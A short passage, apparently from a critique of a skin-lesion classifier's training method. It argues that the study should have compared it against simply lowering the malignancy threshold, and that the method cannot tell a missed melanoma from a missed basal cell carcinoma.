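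The four comparison methods do not include the simplest alternative, which is to lower the probability threshold at which the existing model calls a lesion malignant. That would also trade fatal errors for false alarms, without retraining. Until someone compares the two approaches, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new training method.

The method also can't penalise one mistake more than another unless the labels distinguish them. It treats a missed melanoma like a missed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads. If developers used it on chest X-rays labelled only for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), it would penalise missing an untreated case no more than missing one that already had a drain.
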